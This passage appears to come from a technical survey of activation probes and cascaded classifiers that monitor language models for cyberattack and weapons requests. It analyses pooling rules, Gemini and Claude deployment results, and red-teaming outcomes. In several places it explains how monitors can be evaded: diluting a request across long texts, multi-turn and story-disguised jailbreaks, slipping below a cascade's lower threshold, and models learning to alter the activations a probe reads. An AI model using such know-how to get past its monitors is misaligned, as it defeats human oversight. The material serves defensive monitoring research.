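**Rolling-window attention.** The head computes the attention average over only *w* consecutive tokens, for every possible window, and takes the highest result:

max_t [ Σ_j e^(*a*_j) *c*_j / Σ_j e^(*a*_j) ], with *j* running from *t* − *w* + 1 to *t*

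Kramár and colleagues use windows of ten tokens and ten heads. McKenzie and colleagues' earlier version took plain averages over 40 tokens.

The table applies the simpler rules to a million-token text whose background tokens score −1. One version of the text contains the 20-token harmful passage, and the other contains a single harmless token that scores +5.

| Rule | 20-token harmful passage | One stray token |
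|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.99988 | −0.999994 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Ten-token rolling mean | 5 | −0.4 |

With a threshold of zero, only the rolling mean classifies both cases correctly. The moving average needs a threshold above 2. But a rolling window depends on harmful tokens being close together, so it would do worse if an attacker spread the request thinly through the text.

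Attention reduces dilution but doesn't remove it. If each harmful token has e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of a background token, the average in the example stays above zero up to about 14,860 tokens instead of 120. For a text of a million tokens, each harmful token would need about 10,000 times the weight of a background token. Training only on short prompts does little to push a probe toward such extreme weights.

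### Scoring a text as it grows

An activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones, so a monitor can score each token as soon as the model has processed it. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that does this throughout an answer without running the text through a second model. All the rules above can also update their combined score at each token:

| Rule | What the monitor must store |
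|---|---|
| Mean | Running total and number of tokens |
| Moving average | Latest average and highest so far |
| MultiMax | Highest value so far, for each head |
| Attention | Current average and total weight, for each head |
| Rolling-window attention | Last ten weights and values, and highest window so far, for each head |

The attention probe may seem to need all the earlier tokens, because each new token changes everyone's share of the weight. Kramár and colleagues show that two numbers per head are enough. If *A* is the current average and *Z* the total weight so far, a new token with weight score *a* and value *c* changes them to

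*Z*_new = *Z* + e^*a*

*A*_new = *A* + (e^*a* / *Z*_new)(*c* − *A*)

For example, if *A* is −1 and *Z* is 3, a token with e^*a* = 1 and *c* = 5 raises *Z* to 4 and *A* to 0.5. In practice the monitor stores the logarithm of *Z*, because *Z* can become too large for the computer to represent.

This shortcut works because *q* is the same for every token. *ROM* (2026), a monitor that detects when a model is reasoning for longer than necessary, instead computes a new query from each token, so it has to store 4 KiB per token and reread the whole prefix at every step. A million tokens take about 4 GB of storage, and the total work grows with the square of the length.

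Early in a text, the running attention average covers only a few tokens, so it can swing widely before it settles. If the monitor can raise an alarm at any moment, the operator should set the threshold using the highest score that harmless texts reach at any point, because their final scores will be lower. Kramár and colleagues tested only complete prompts, so their results don't measure how well any of these probes would interrupt an answer.

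### How Google tested the rules on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They list 3,175 training examples, none of them long prompts: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. They also say they trained on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, but the list has no separate entry for these.

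They chose thresholds on other short prompts and tested on nine sets. The last column below gives each set's share of the weighted error, which they use as their summary measure.

| Test set | Contents | Kind of prompt in training data? | Share of weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Harmless coding requests | Yes | 44% |
| Long ordinary prompts | The same kind of request with whole code repositories | No | 44% |
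| Short hard negatives | Harmless security questions | Yes | 1.8% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Harmless conversations about security | Yes | 1.8% |
| Short attacks | Requests that experts labelled harmful | Yes | 1.8% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that gradually become malicious | Yes | 1.8% |
| Long attacks | A harmful request with whole code repositories | No | 1.8% |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks disguised with published methods | No | 1.8% |
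| Rewritten attacks | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro hid in a story | No | 1.8% |

The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. The published totals can be reproduced by applying each weight to the average over its group of test sets, which gives the shares in the table. Missing every long attack would add only 1.75 percentage points to a probe's weighted error, the same as flagging an extra 4% of the long ordinary prompts. This weighting suits a service in which attacks are very rare, but the weighted error is a weak indicator of whether a probe handles long attacks, so the separate columns matter more here.

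The long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The request therefore stayed in one piece, which is the easiest case for a ten-token window.

### Results on long prompts

All figures in the table are percentages. The first seven monitors are probes, and the last three are language models that read the prompt and judge it.

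| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13 | 0.5 | 63.32 | 8.20 | 70.48 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 5.41 | 75.41 | 2.95 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 87.88 | 0.0 | 35.91 | 3.28 | 2.40 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.76 | 30.50 | 3.28 | 5.17 | 5.35 |
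| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 3.03 | 1.23 | 26.25 | 11.48 | 2.41 | 2.64 |
| Same training, MultiMax in use | 1.73 | 1.85 | 22.01 | 11.48 | 3.58 | 2.50 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 29.34 | 4.92 | 3.33 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06 | 0.7 | 13.51 | 19.67 | 8.74 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42 | 0.2 | 20.85 | 13.11 | 10.64 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41 | 0.2 | 27.41 | 14.75 | 10.64 | 3.71 |

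The two linear probes received the same kind of training but combine scores differently. The probe that used the mean missed almost every long attack. The one that used a moving average caught nearly all of them, but it also flagged more than one in eight long ordinary prompts and three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations. These results show the trade-off between dilution and false alarms. However, Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they had tuned their training for larger probes, so a better-trained linear probe might do better with either rule.

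Attention and rolling-window attention both use the small neural network, so comparing them shows more clearly what the window adds. With the window, misses on long attacks fell from 87.88% to 3.03%, while false alarms on long ordinary prompts rose from none to 1.23%. The percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, of which plain attention missed 203 and rolling-window attention missed 7. The paper lists much larger numbers of long attacks, but even with 231, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

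Kramár and colleagues write that attention's softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", but this contradicts their table, in which the attention probe flagged none of the 812 long ordinary prompts. The probe failed by missing attacks, as we would expect from dilution.

MultiMax erred in the opposite direction, missing only one long attack but flagging 63 ordinary prompts. Some other versions flagged far more. A probe trained with attention but used with MultiMax flagged 43.97% of the long ordinary prompts, and one with 20 heads flagged 82.14% even though its training also used the maximum. The version in the table that was trained with rolling windows and then used with MultiMax flagged only 1.85%. The rule used in training evidently matters as well as the rule used afterward, but Kramár and colleagues caution that results for this version vary widely between training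 runs.

Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem. The attention probe then missed 1.34% of long attacks, so its earlier failure came from its training data, not from a limit on what attention can represent. This training cost 22 times as much. In a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take about 11 GB at 16-bit precision, so the data soon exceed the training hardware's memory. A developer who can afford this training may not need a new pooling rule, but rolling windows gave similar results on long attacks after training only on short prompts.

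Kramár and colleagues also searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search started from attention and soon arrived at MultiMax on its own. The final design takes both the highest and the lowest value in each head. It missed 4.76% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.53%. The researchers trained this design only on short prompts, but the search scored candidates partly on long ones, so the result is weaker evidence that a probe can handle long prompts when none were used to develop it.

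Rolling-window probes did no better than attention probes when the training and test data were similar. Both had a median AUROC of about 0.98 on a set of public classification tasks, using activations from Gemma 2 9B.

### Results on conversations and jailbreaks

No pooling rule solved the problem of multi-turn attacks. The selected probe missed 26.25% of them and flagged 11.48% of the harmless conversations. The moving average missed only 5.41% of the attacks, but it flagged three quarters of legitimate conversations about security, which would make it useless to the people who have them. An attack that builds up over several turns may have no ten-token passage that looks clearly harmful, and there were only 41 training examples to learn the pattern from.

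The figures for harmless conversations are also imprecise, because the test set appears to have had only 61 of them. If so, the selected probe flagged 7, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 12, and the moving-average probe flagged 46. The difference between the two probes is convincing, but the difference between the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash could easily be chance.

The mean-pooled linear probe missed 70.48% of known jailbreaks, while plain attention missed 2.40% and the selected probe missed 2.41%. The jailbreaks are short prompts, so dilution over a long text can't explain the linear probe's high miss rate, and a rolling window adds nothing over attention. These percentages are averages over a list of published methods, so they understate the risk from a real attacker, who could try several methods and keep using the one that works.

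The attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories were much harder to detect. Another automated check confirmed that the model's answer to each one was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these attacks, compared with 22.97% for the rolling-trained probe with MultiMax and 20.65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Did a probe beat the language models?

In Kramár and colleagues' main table, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error at 2.04%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.21%. The rolling-trained probe with MultiMax had 2.50% and the selected probe had 2.64%. Both beat Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, at 3.71%, but the table does not support their claim that the MultiMax probe outperformed every language model they tested.

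The claim may come from an earlier version of the measure, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With those weights, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But plain attention also had an error of 0.94%, even though it missed 92.21% of the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues changed the weights because the earlier ones led to very high miss rates. Probes have an advantage when false alarms dominate the measure, because their thresholds can be adjusted to suit the weights, while the language models returned only a verdict.

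The error bars are wide, and many overlap. For the probes, they show how much repeating the training with new random starting values would change the result, and for Flash, they reflect the limited size of the test sets. It is therefore uncertain whether Flash or the best probes rank higher, and which is more useful depends on the task. The selected probe missed fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks than Flash, but more multi-turn and rewritten attacks. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. Kramár and colleagues also combine the two, letting Flash decide uncertain cases.

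### Following the score through a chain of thought

All the rules so far reduce a text to one number and ignore the order in which scores rose and fell, though that order can be informative. For the jailbreaks in *Before the Last Token*, scores for the missed attacks were typically high on the embedded request and then collapsed. A statistical model of this pattern caught many of these attacks and raised fewer false alarms on XSTest than the final-token probe.

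In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied such patterns in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They aimed to predict from the prompt and the chain whether the final answer would be harmful. Reading the chain is not always enough, because in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the chain looked safe but the answer was harmful.

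Their monitor works in four steps:

1. At each of 12 to 14 layers, a small neural network turns every token's activation into a shorter vector.
2. For each entry of this vector, the monitor keeps the highest value so far.
3. It computes a weighted sum of those highest values at each layer, combines the layers and applies the sigmoid. This gives a probability of harm at every token, and the sequence of probabilities is the trajectory.
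4. It calculates statistics of the trajectory and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

The probability can fall even though the stored values never do. If two entries have weights of 1 and −1 and their highest values so far are 3 and 0, they contribute 3 in total. If the second entry later reaches 2, the total falls to 1.

The statistics fall into six groups: overall summaries, trends, averages for each third of the chain, jumps where the prompt ends and the chain begins, peaks and sustained runs, and the position of the maximum. In a made-up trajectory of 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, the mean is 0.575, the largest fall from a peak is 0.5, and half the values are above 0.7. The last value divided by the maximum is 0.44, which might mean that the model's reasoning moved toward a harmful answer and then away from it. For harmfulness, the most important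 statistics described where the trajectory ended, and two of the six groups performed nearly as well as all six.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. For harmful answers, they used WildGuardMix, ToxicChat, BeaverTails and Aegis, another collection of labelled conversations. They trained the probe on each dataset and tested it on all four, which gave 112 combinations across the seven models. The baseline was the same probe's static score, its value at the end of the chain.

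Using the trajectory raised AUROC by an average of 0.217 in the 34 combinations where the static probe scored below 0.70. There was little to gain where the static probe already did well. The trajectory added little or nothing on ToxicChat. For the Qwen3-4B probe trained on WildGuardMix and tested on Aegis, it lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.875 to 0.863.

Some of the large gains may have little to do with timing. The static probe for Gemma 4 12B had an AUROC of 0.307 on Aegis, and using the trajectory raised it to 0.802, but reversing the static score would have given 0.693. The random forest also had extra labelled examples, based on how each model answered, whereas the probe trained on texts inserted into a fixed template. The comparison would be fairer if the static probe had the same extra examples.

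The paper also gives two incompatible descriptions of its evaluation. According to one appendix, the random forest was trained and tested on different parts of the test data, which would make the results an upper limit, but according to another, it was trained on a separate training set. The second description probably applies to the comparison on Aegis, for which the paper names separate training data for the forest.

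The trajectory did not clearly help in the cases that motivated the work. For harmful answers that followed a safe-looking chain, both the static probe and the trajectory classifier caught about 40% at a false positive rate of 5%. The trajectory classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but these groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

Simple pooling improved results much more consistently. On WildGuardMix, probes that used only the last token had a mean AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.913 for average pooling and 0.925 for max pooling. The last-token score changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so the result depended heavily on which token the monitor read. The gap between average and max pooling was small, unlike in the Gemini results, but these probes trained on at most 8,192 tokens per text, where dilution is much less severe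 than at 900,000.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tried to predict wrong answers to mathematics problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. When they trained the random forest on six categories of MATH and tested it on the seventh, the trajectory raised the AUROC by 0.063 on average. But when they trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the five Llama and Qwen models gained nothing in either direction. The two Gemma models gained 0.243 and 0.566 on GSM8K, where their static probes were weakest.

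A full trajectory is available only when the chain of thought ends, so a monitor that needs it can block the answer but can't stop the reasoning early. For mathematical errors, the first 5% of the chain was almost as informative as the whole. The signal for harmful answers built up over a larger share of the chain but levelled off after about 1,000 tokens, so a monitor could often predict harm well before a long chain finished.

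## Passing uncertain cases to a language model

In Google's cyber tests, the selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Flash missed fewer attacks rewritten as stories. A cascade can use both without the cost of running Flash on every request. The probe scores every request, and a language model reads only those with uncertain scores.

### The two-threshold rule and its cost

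Kramár and colleagues give their cascade a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂.

| Probe score | Outcome |
|---|---|
| τ₁ or lower | The request passes |
| Between τ₁ and τ₂ | The language model decides |
| τ₂ or higher | The monitor flags the request |

The average cost per request is

cost = probe cost + escalated share × language-model cost

where the escalated share is the fraction of requests that reach the language model. If requests differ in length, the last factor should be the average cost of the escalated ones. A cascade that escalates mostly million-token prompts costs far more than its escalated share suggests.

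Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and sets the thresholds at 0.1 and 0.95. The probe might sort them like this:

| | Passed by the probe | Sent to the language model | Flagged by the probe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 32 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmless | 949,892 | 49,968 | 40 | 999,900 |

If the language model flags 28 of the 32 harmful requests it checks and 250 of the harmless ones, the cascade catches 88 harmful requests and raises 290 false alarms. Suppose a language-model check takes 1 unit of compute and a probe score takes 0.0001. The average per request is then 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0501 units, about a twentieth of the compute needed to check every request with the language model. The probe accounts for only 0.2% of that average, so a probe that used ten times as much compute would raise it by about 2%, while halving the share of requests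 escalated would nearly halve it.

The cascade misses 12 attacks. A better language model could catch the four that the current one read and let through, but not the eight that the probe passed, because those never reach the language model. This cascade's recall therefore cannot exceed 92%, however good the second stage is. Attackers can exploit this gap by disguising requests to get them past the probe, just as they can exploit early exit inside a probe.

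The upper threshold saves little compute when harm is rare, since removing it would send only 100 more requests to the language model. It mainly prevents the language model from overriding the probe on the highest-scoring requests.

### Choosing the thresholds

An operator chooses both thresholds on labelled validation data that was not used to train the probe. The simplest method escalates every case scoring between *t* − δ and *t* + δ, where *t* is the probe's ordinary alarm threshold, and increases δ until the budget runs out. Because mistakes may not be spread evenly around *t*, Kramár and colleagues also try every pair of thresholds. They compute the cost and weighted error of each pair and keep the pairs that no other pair beats on both. To reach a cost between those of two pairs, an operator can choose between them at random for each request, which gives an average of their costs and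 errors.

The lower threshold needs particular care because attacks that score below it get no further check. If 4 of 200 harmful validation examples fall below it, the measured miss rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The examples should also include disguised attacks, since a probe that catches plainly worded harmful requests can still miss the same requests in disguise.

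Sending more requests to the language model can increase errors as well as cost. Suppose that, among the requests the probe passed in the example, the language model would catch 7 of the 8 attacks but also flag 720 of the 949,892 harmless requests. Lowering τ₁ until the language model reads all of these requests would raise the number of attacks caught from 88 to 95 and false alarms from 290 to 1,010. This is an improvement only if the operator considers one missed attack worse than about 103 false alarms. In general, widening the range of scores sent to the language model helps only where it makes fewer or less serious mistakes than the probe, and a probe is usually most reliable at its extreme scores.

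The same applies to very high probe scores. Flash missed more of the known jailbreaks than the selected probe did, so sending it the ones that the probe scores very high would probably mean missing some of them.

### How much a cascade saves

McKenzie and colleagues tested cascades on their six datasets of high-stakes conversations. They ranked the conversations by probe score and sent the *k*% closest to the median to a language model. For those conversations, they averaged the probe's and the language model's scores. The rest kept their probe scores. They varied *k* from 10 to 100 and measured the mean AUROC.

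For most language models, the cascade matched the accuracy of the model alone with a third to a half of the compute. Combined with the probe, for example, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well when it read only 40% of the conversations as it did alone on all of them. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma with one billion parameters to the probe improved accuracy, even though Gemma alone did worse than the probe. The prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the best monitor in the study, was the exception, because adding the probe reduced compute but did not raise its peak accuracy.

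Their selection rule would need changes to work on ordinary traffic. Half the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the classes. When only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the median is the score of a typical harmless request, and the requests closest to it don't need checking. An operator should centre the range on the alarm threshold instead. The balanced test sets may also explain why the savings were modest, because a monitor can't dismiss most of its inputs without the language model when half of them are high-stakes.

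Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), found a larger saving in tests on prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. Their cascade has only a lower threshold. Prompts that score below it pass, and a large Claude model fine-tuned as a classifier decides the rest alone. Several kinds of first stage, including a linear probe with a moving average, cut the cost to less than a tenth with no significant loss of accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, which is more relevant to a working monitor than the full measure.

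The best alternative to the probe was a copy of the guarded model's final layer, retrained to classify prompts. Used alone, this layer was about as accurate as a separate classifier costing a quarter as much as the guarded model. The probe's accuracy fell between that of classifiers costing 2% and 9% as much. But the probe is cheaper than the retrained layer, which leaves more of the budget for the second stage. Anthropic keeps the real costs confidential, so the researchers assumed 0.1% of the guarded model's cost for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer. If the second stage costs as much as the guarded model, a total budget of 5% of that model's cost is enough to escalate 4.9% of harmless prompts with the probe, but only 0.75% with the retrained layer. The probe was therefore the best first stage for budgets below 5%, though that cutoff depends on the assumed costs.

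At some thresholds, the cascade was slightly more accurate than its second stage alone. Cunningham and Peng's team attribute this to the two stages making uncorrelated errors. A harmless prompt that would fool the large classifier often gets a low score from the probe, so it never reaches the large classifier to cause a false alarm. If the threshold is too high, many attacks don't reach the large classifier either, and the cascade can do worse than the probe alone. The researchers warn that the gain may disappear against people who look for prompts that the probe misses. Their test included 2,500 prompts from human attackers, but those attackers had been targeting other classifiers.

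Kramár and colleagues report that deferring 8% of queries to a model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone. They also report a cascade with a lower error than Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. These two results appear to describe different points on the same curve of error against cost. If every query cost the same, deferring 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and one fiftieth of the cost would correspond to deferring only 2%. However, the prompts vary so much in length that the share of queries deferred can differ from the share of cost.

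Past a certain point, further deferral raised the error in their tests too. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost, even though the comparison favoured Pro by not counting the cost of its reasoning tokens. But the error bars overlap for most of the curve, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best points using the test data. They argue that this is harmless because they varied only one parameter, but it still makes those points look somewhat better than they would on new data. The evidence that the cascade is cheaper than Flash is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

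### Training the probe for Claude

The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is the most thoroughly documented cascade that starts with a linear probe. Cunningham and colleagues built it to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe has to score an answer while Claude is still writing it, but each training label applies to a whole request and answer.

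This causes a problem when a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same innocent sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for those sentences towards 0.5, because half the examples that contain them are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues make two changes to avoid this.

They first average the probe's scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't condemn a whole exchange. They then weight the loss at each position *t* by

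weight at *t* = e^(*m*_t) / Σ e^(*m*_j)

where *m*_t is the average score of the window ending at *t* and the sum covers every position in the exchange. If the innocent opening of a harmful exchange has averages of −3 and the harmful part has averages of +3, each position in the opening has about 1/400 of the weight of a harmful one, since e⁶ is about 403. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the highest scores, which are the likeliest false alarms.

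When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the window because it requires storing only one number between tokens. The probe reads the activations of all layers joined into one vector. Training used about a quarter of the available examples, and using more did not help. The labels were probabilities from a large text classifier, but yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get harmful answers out of models. They set thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The window and the weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both worked best. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and more succeeded with every smaller selection of layers. The probe nearly matched a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5,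 a small commercial model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### Combining the two scores

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the production system calls the Haiku classifier, which reads the exchange as text. The final score is a weighted sum:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are the raw values before the sigmoid. With a hypothetical alarm threshold of zero, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4 give 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the exchange passes. If the probe score is 6 instead, the total is 1.5 and the system refuses, although the classifier on its own would have let the exchange through. The system uses the probe's score both to decide whether to escalate and to help determine the verdict.

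Averaging helps if the two monitors make different mistakes. On the test attacks, the Haiku classifier's ranking agreed less with the probe's than with a smaller text classifier's. Low agreement could also mean that one monitor is worse, but combining the probe and the Haiku classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only a little. The researchers chose the weights on the test set, which makes the results look better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and Haiku classifier.

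### The forty-fold saving and the refusal rate

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which let through about 99% of those queries. The system as a whole flagged 0.05% of traffic.

The paper compares four systems. An exchange classifier is a text classifier that reads the answer together with its request.

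| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. Relative to the separate classifiers that the exchange classifier replaced, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of the reduction also doesn't come from cascading, because an updated second-stage classifier alone cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of three.

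The formula for total compute accounts well for the reduction from using a probe. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of the second stage. With a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

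The production system's low refusal rate is less impressive than the paper's main comparison suggests. The paper compares 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for its first system, but in the paper's table the older design has a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the two systems that use only exchange classifiers refuse less than the production system. The 0.05% also includes any correct refusals, so it is not a false positive rate. The probe's clear benefit was a large reduction in compute at a similar refusal rate.

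### What the red-teaming found

Hired testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the production system. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions in a set. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no method that got answers to all eight questions with that much detail.

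One discovery is too few to rank the four systems. If attempts were independent and the production system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, the chance would still be about 12%. Attempts by the same person are not independent, which weakens the evidence further. The results are consistent with the production system being at least as robust as the others, but they can't confirm that it is the most robust.

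A bounty programme can also miss methods that more determined attackers find. No tester in the programme for the cascade of two text classifiers found a way to get the model to answer every question in nearly full detail, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Other deployments

Kramár and colleagues don't describe what Google's deployed monitor does after a probe raises an alarm. OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first is a fast text classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology. Checking the topic is a simpler task than the one Anthropic's probe performs, but such a filter has to escalate ordinary biology lessons along with attacks.

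Some deployments use probes without passing uncertain cases to a language model. Staff of Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining models' internals, describe one such system in Latent Space. It runs at the Japanese company Rakuten and finds personal data token by token before requests go to outside providers. Rakuten could not train on its customers' real data, so probes trained on synthetic examples had to work on real ones, in both English and Japanese. Goodfire's staff argue that probes are cheaper to operate than a language-model judge, partly because they don't require hosting a second large model.

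Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) extends the approach to reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a high score on a task. The company claims that its probes detect this efficiently, in real time and at scale. Goodfire has also used probe signals to reward or penalise models during training. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire's tests so far involved models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones. Training on a probe's signal differs from monitoring because the model can learn to change the activations that the probe reads.

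### A language model or more terms in the probe

When a linear probe gives an uncertain result, an operator can call a language model or, as Oldfield and colleagues do, compute higher-order terms from the same activation. None of the cascade experiments above compares these two methods on the same data.

The main argument for using a language model is that it is more likely than a polynomial probe to make different mistakes from the linear probe. It has its own weights and reads the whole text again. The polynomial's extra terms are computed from the same averaged activation the linear probe uses, so they can't recover a passage lost in the average. In Anthropic's tests, the probe and the text classifier complemented each other even though they were trained on the same body of examples. The two stages can still share errors, however. If a legitimate kind of chemistry question is labeled harmful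 in the training data, both will probably learn to flag it.

Higher-order terms add almost no delay, while a language model has to process the conversation before it can return a verdict. Only escalated requests wait, so most users never notice the delay. But if the answer is being streamed, the service has to either hold back text until the language model finishes or show text that it may have to withdraw. Reusing stored computation from earlier in the conversation shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

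The two options need different maintenance. Higher-order terms need no second model, but like the linear probe they depend on the activations of one model and need retraining when it changes. Anthropic, for example, developed its probe on Claude Sonnet 4 but needed one that read Sonnet 4.5's activations for production. A text classifier can be reused when the guarded model changes, but someone has to host and update it. Changing the probe also changes which requests reach the classifier, and the weights that combine their scores may then need adjusting.

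For a large service, it makes sense to use both, computing the extra terms for every request before deciding which to escalate. If the extra terms reduced the escalated share from 5.5% to 3%, they would cut the language model's cost by about 45%. They could also raise the scores of some attacks that a linear probe would miss. Such misses are the only errors the language model cannot correct, because it sees only escalated requests.

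## Testing whether a richer monitor beats a linear probe

Computing extra polynomial terms for every request is worthwhile only if they catch harm that a linear probe would miss. Published comparisons often leave this uncertain, because gains of a point or two are common and the way researchers train the linear probe can change the result by more than that.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

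An operator can compare a candidate monitor with a linear probe in six steps:

1. Give the linear probe the same tuning budget as its rival. If the rival gets 50 combinations of layer, penalty and learning rate, the linear probe should get 50 too, along with the same choice of pooling rules. Otherwise a better pooling rule can look like a better classifier.
2. Match size or cost. The candidate should also beat a plain neural network with as many parameters, and a linear probe that uses its extra parameters to read more layers. On Gemma 3 27B, a linear probe on every layer has about a third of a million weights, roughly as many as one extra degree of a TPC.
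3. Train each design many times with different random seeds, choose among the runs on validation data, and report how much the runs vary.
4. Set each monitor's threshold separately on the same harmless traffic, so that both have the same low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Then compare how many harmful inputs they catch. With a shared threshold of 0.5, one monitor may catch more simply because it flags more of everything.
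5. Run both monitors on data from other sources, keeping the thresholds from step 4, and count the false alarms as well as the catches.
6. Report the uncertainty of the difference between the two monitors, using test data that played no part in the earlier choices.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that, at the second step, they did not compare their designs with probes that read every layer, such as Anthropic's probe for Claude.

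### An undertrained baseline

An appendix by Kramár and colleagues shows how much the first step can matter. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B activations for a set of public classification tasks and compared them with the logistic regression results for the same tasks from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The table gives AUROCs for some of the tasks.

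| Task | Their linear probe | Logistic regression | Their attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology news | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Justice | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Median of nine tasks | 0.8145 | 0.9513 | 0.9834 |

Logistic regression also produces a linear probe, so the gap between the first two columns cannot come from a limit on what linear probes can represent. The attention probe gains 0.169 over the paper's own linear probe but only 0.032 over logistic regression, so about four fifths of its apparent advantage disappears.

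Kramár and colleagues attribute their standard linear probe's weak performance to their training settings, which they had tuned for probes with at least 10 or 100 times as many parameters. Pooling may also have contributed, because their probe averages over tokens, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues use only the last token. The weak probe did well on technology news, so testing it only on one easy task would not have exposed the problem.

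A better check is to fit logistic regression with a standard package on the same pooled activations. With a penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so every solver that runs to completion finds the same weights. If this probe does clearly better than the linear baseline, the baseline needs more work.

The linear probes in the Gemini cyber tests came from the same training code, so their error rates are probably too high as well.

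Language-model monitors need comparable tuning. Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternatives to their prompt for the Gemini monitors, but none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks.

### Random seeds

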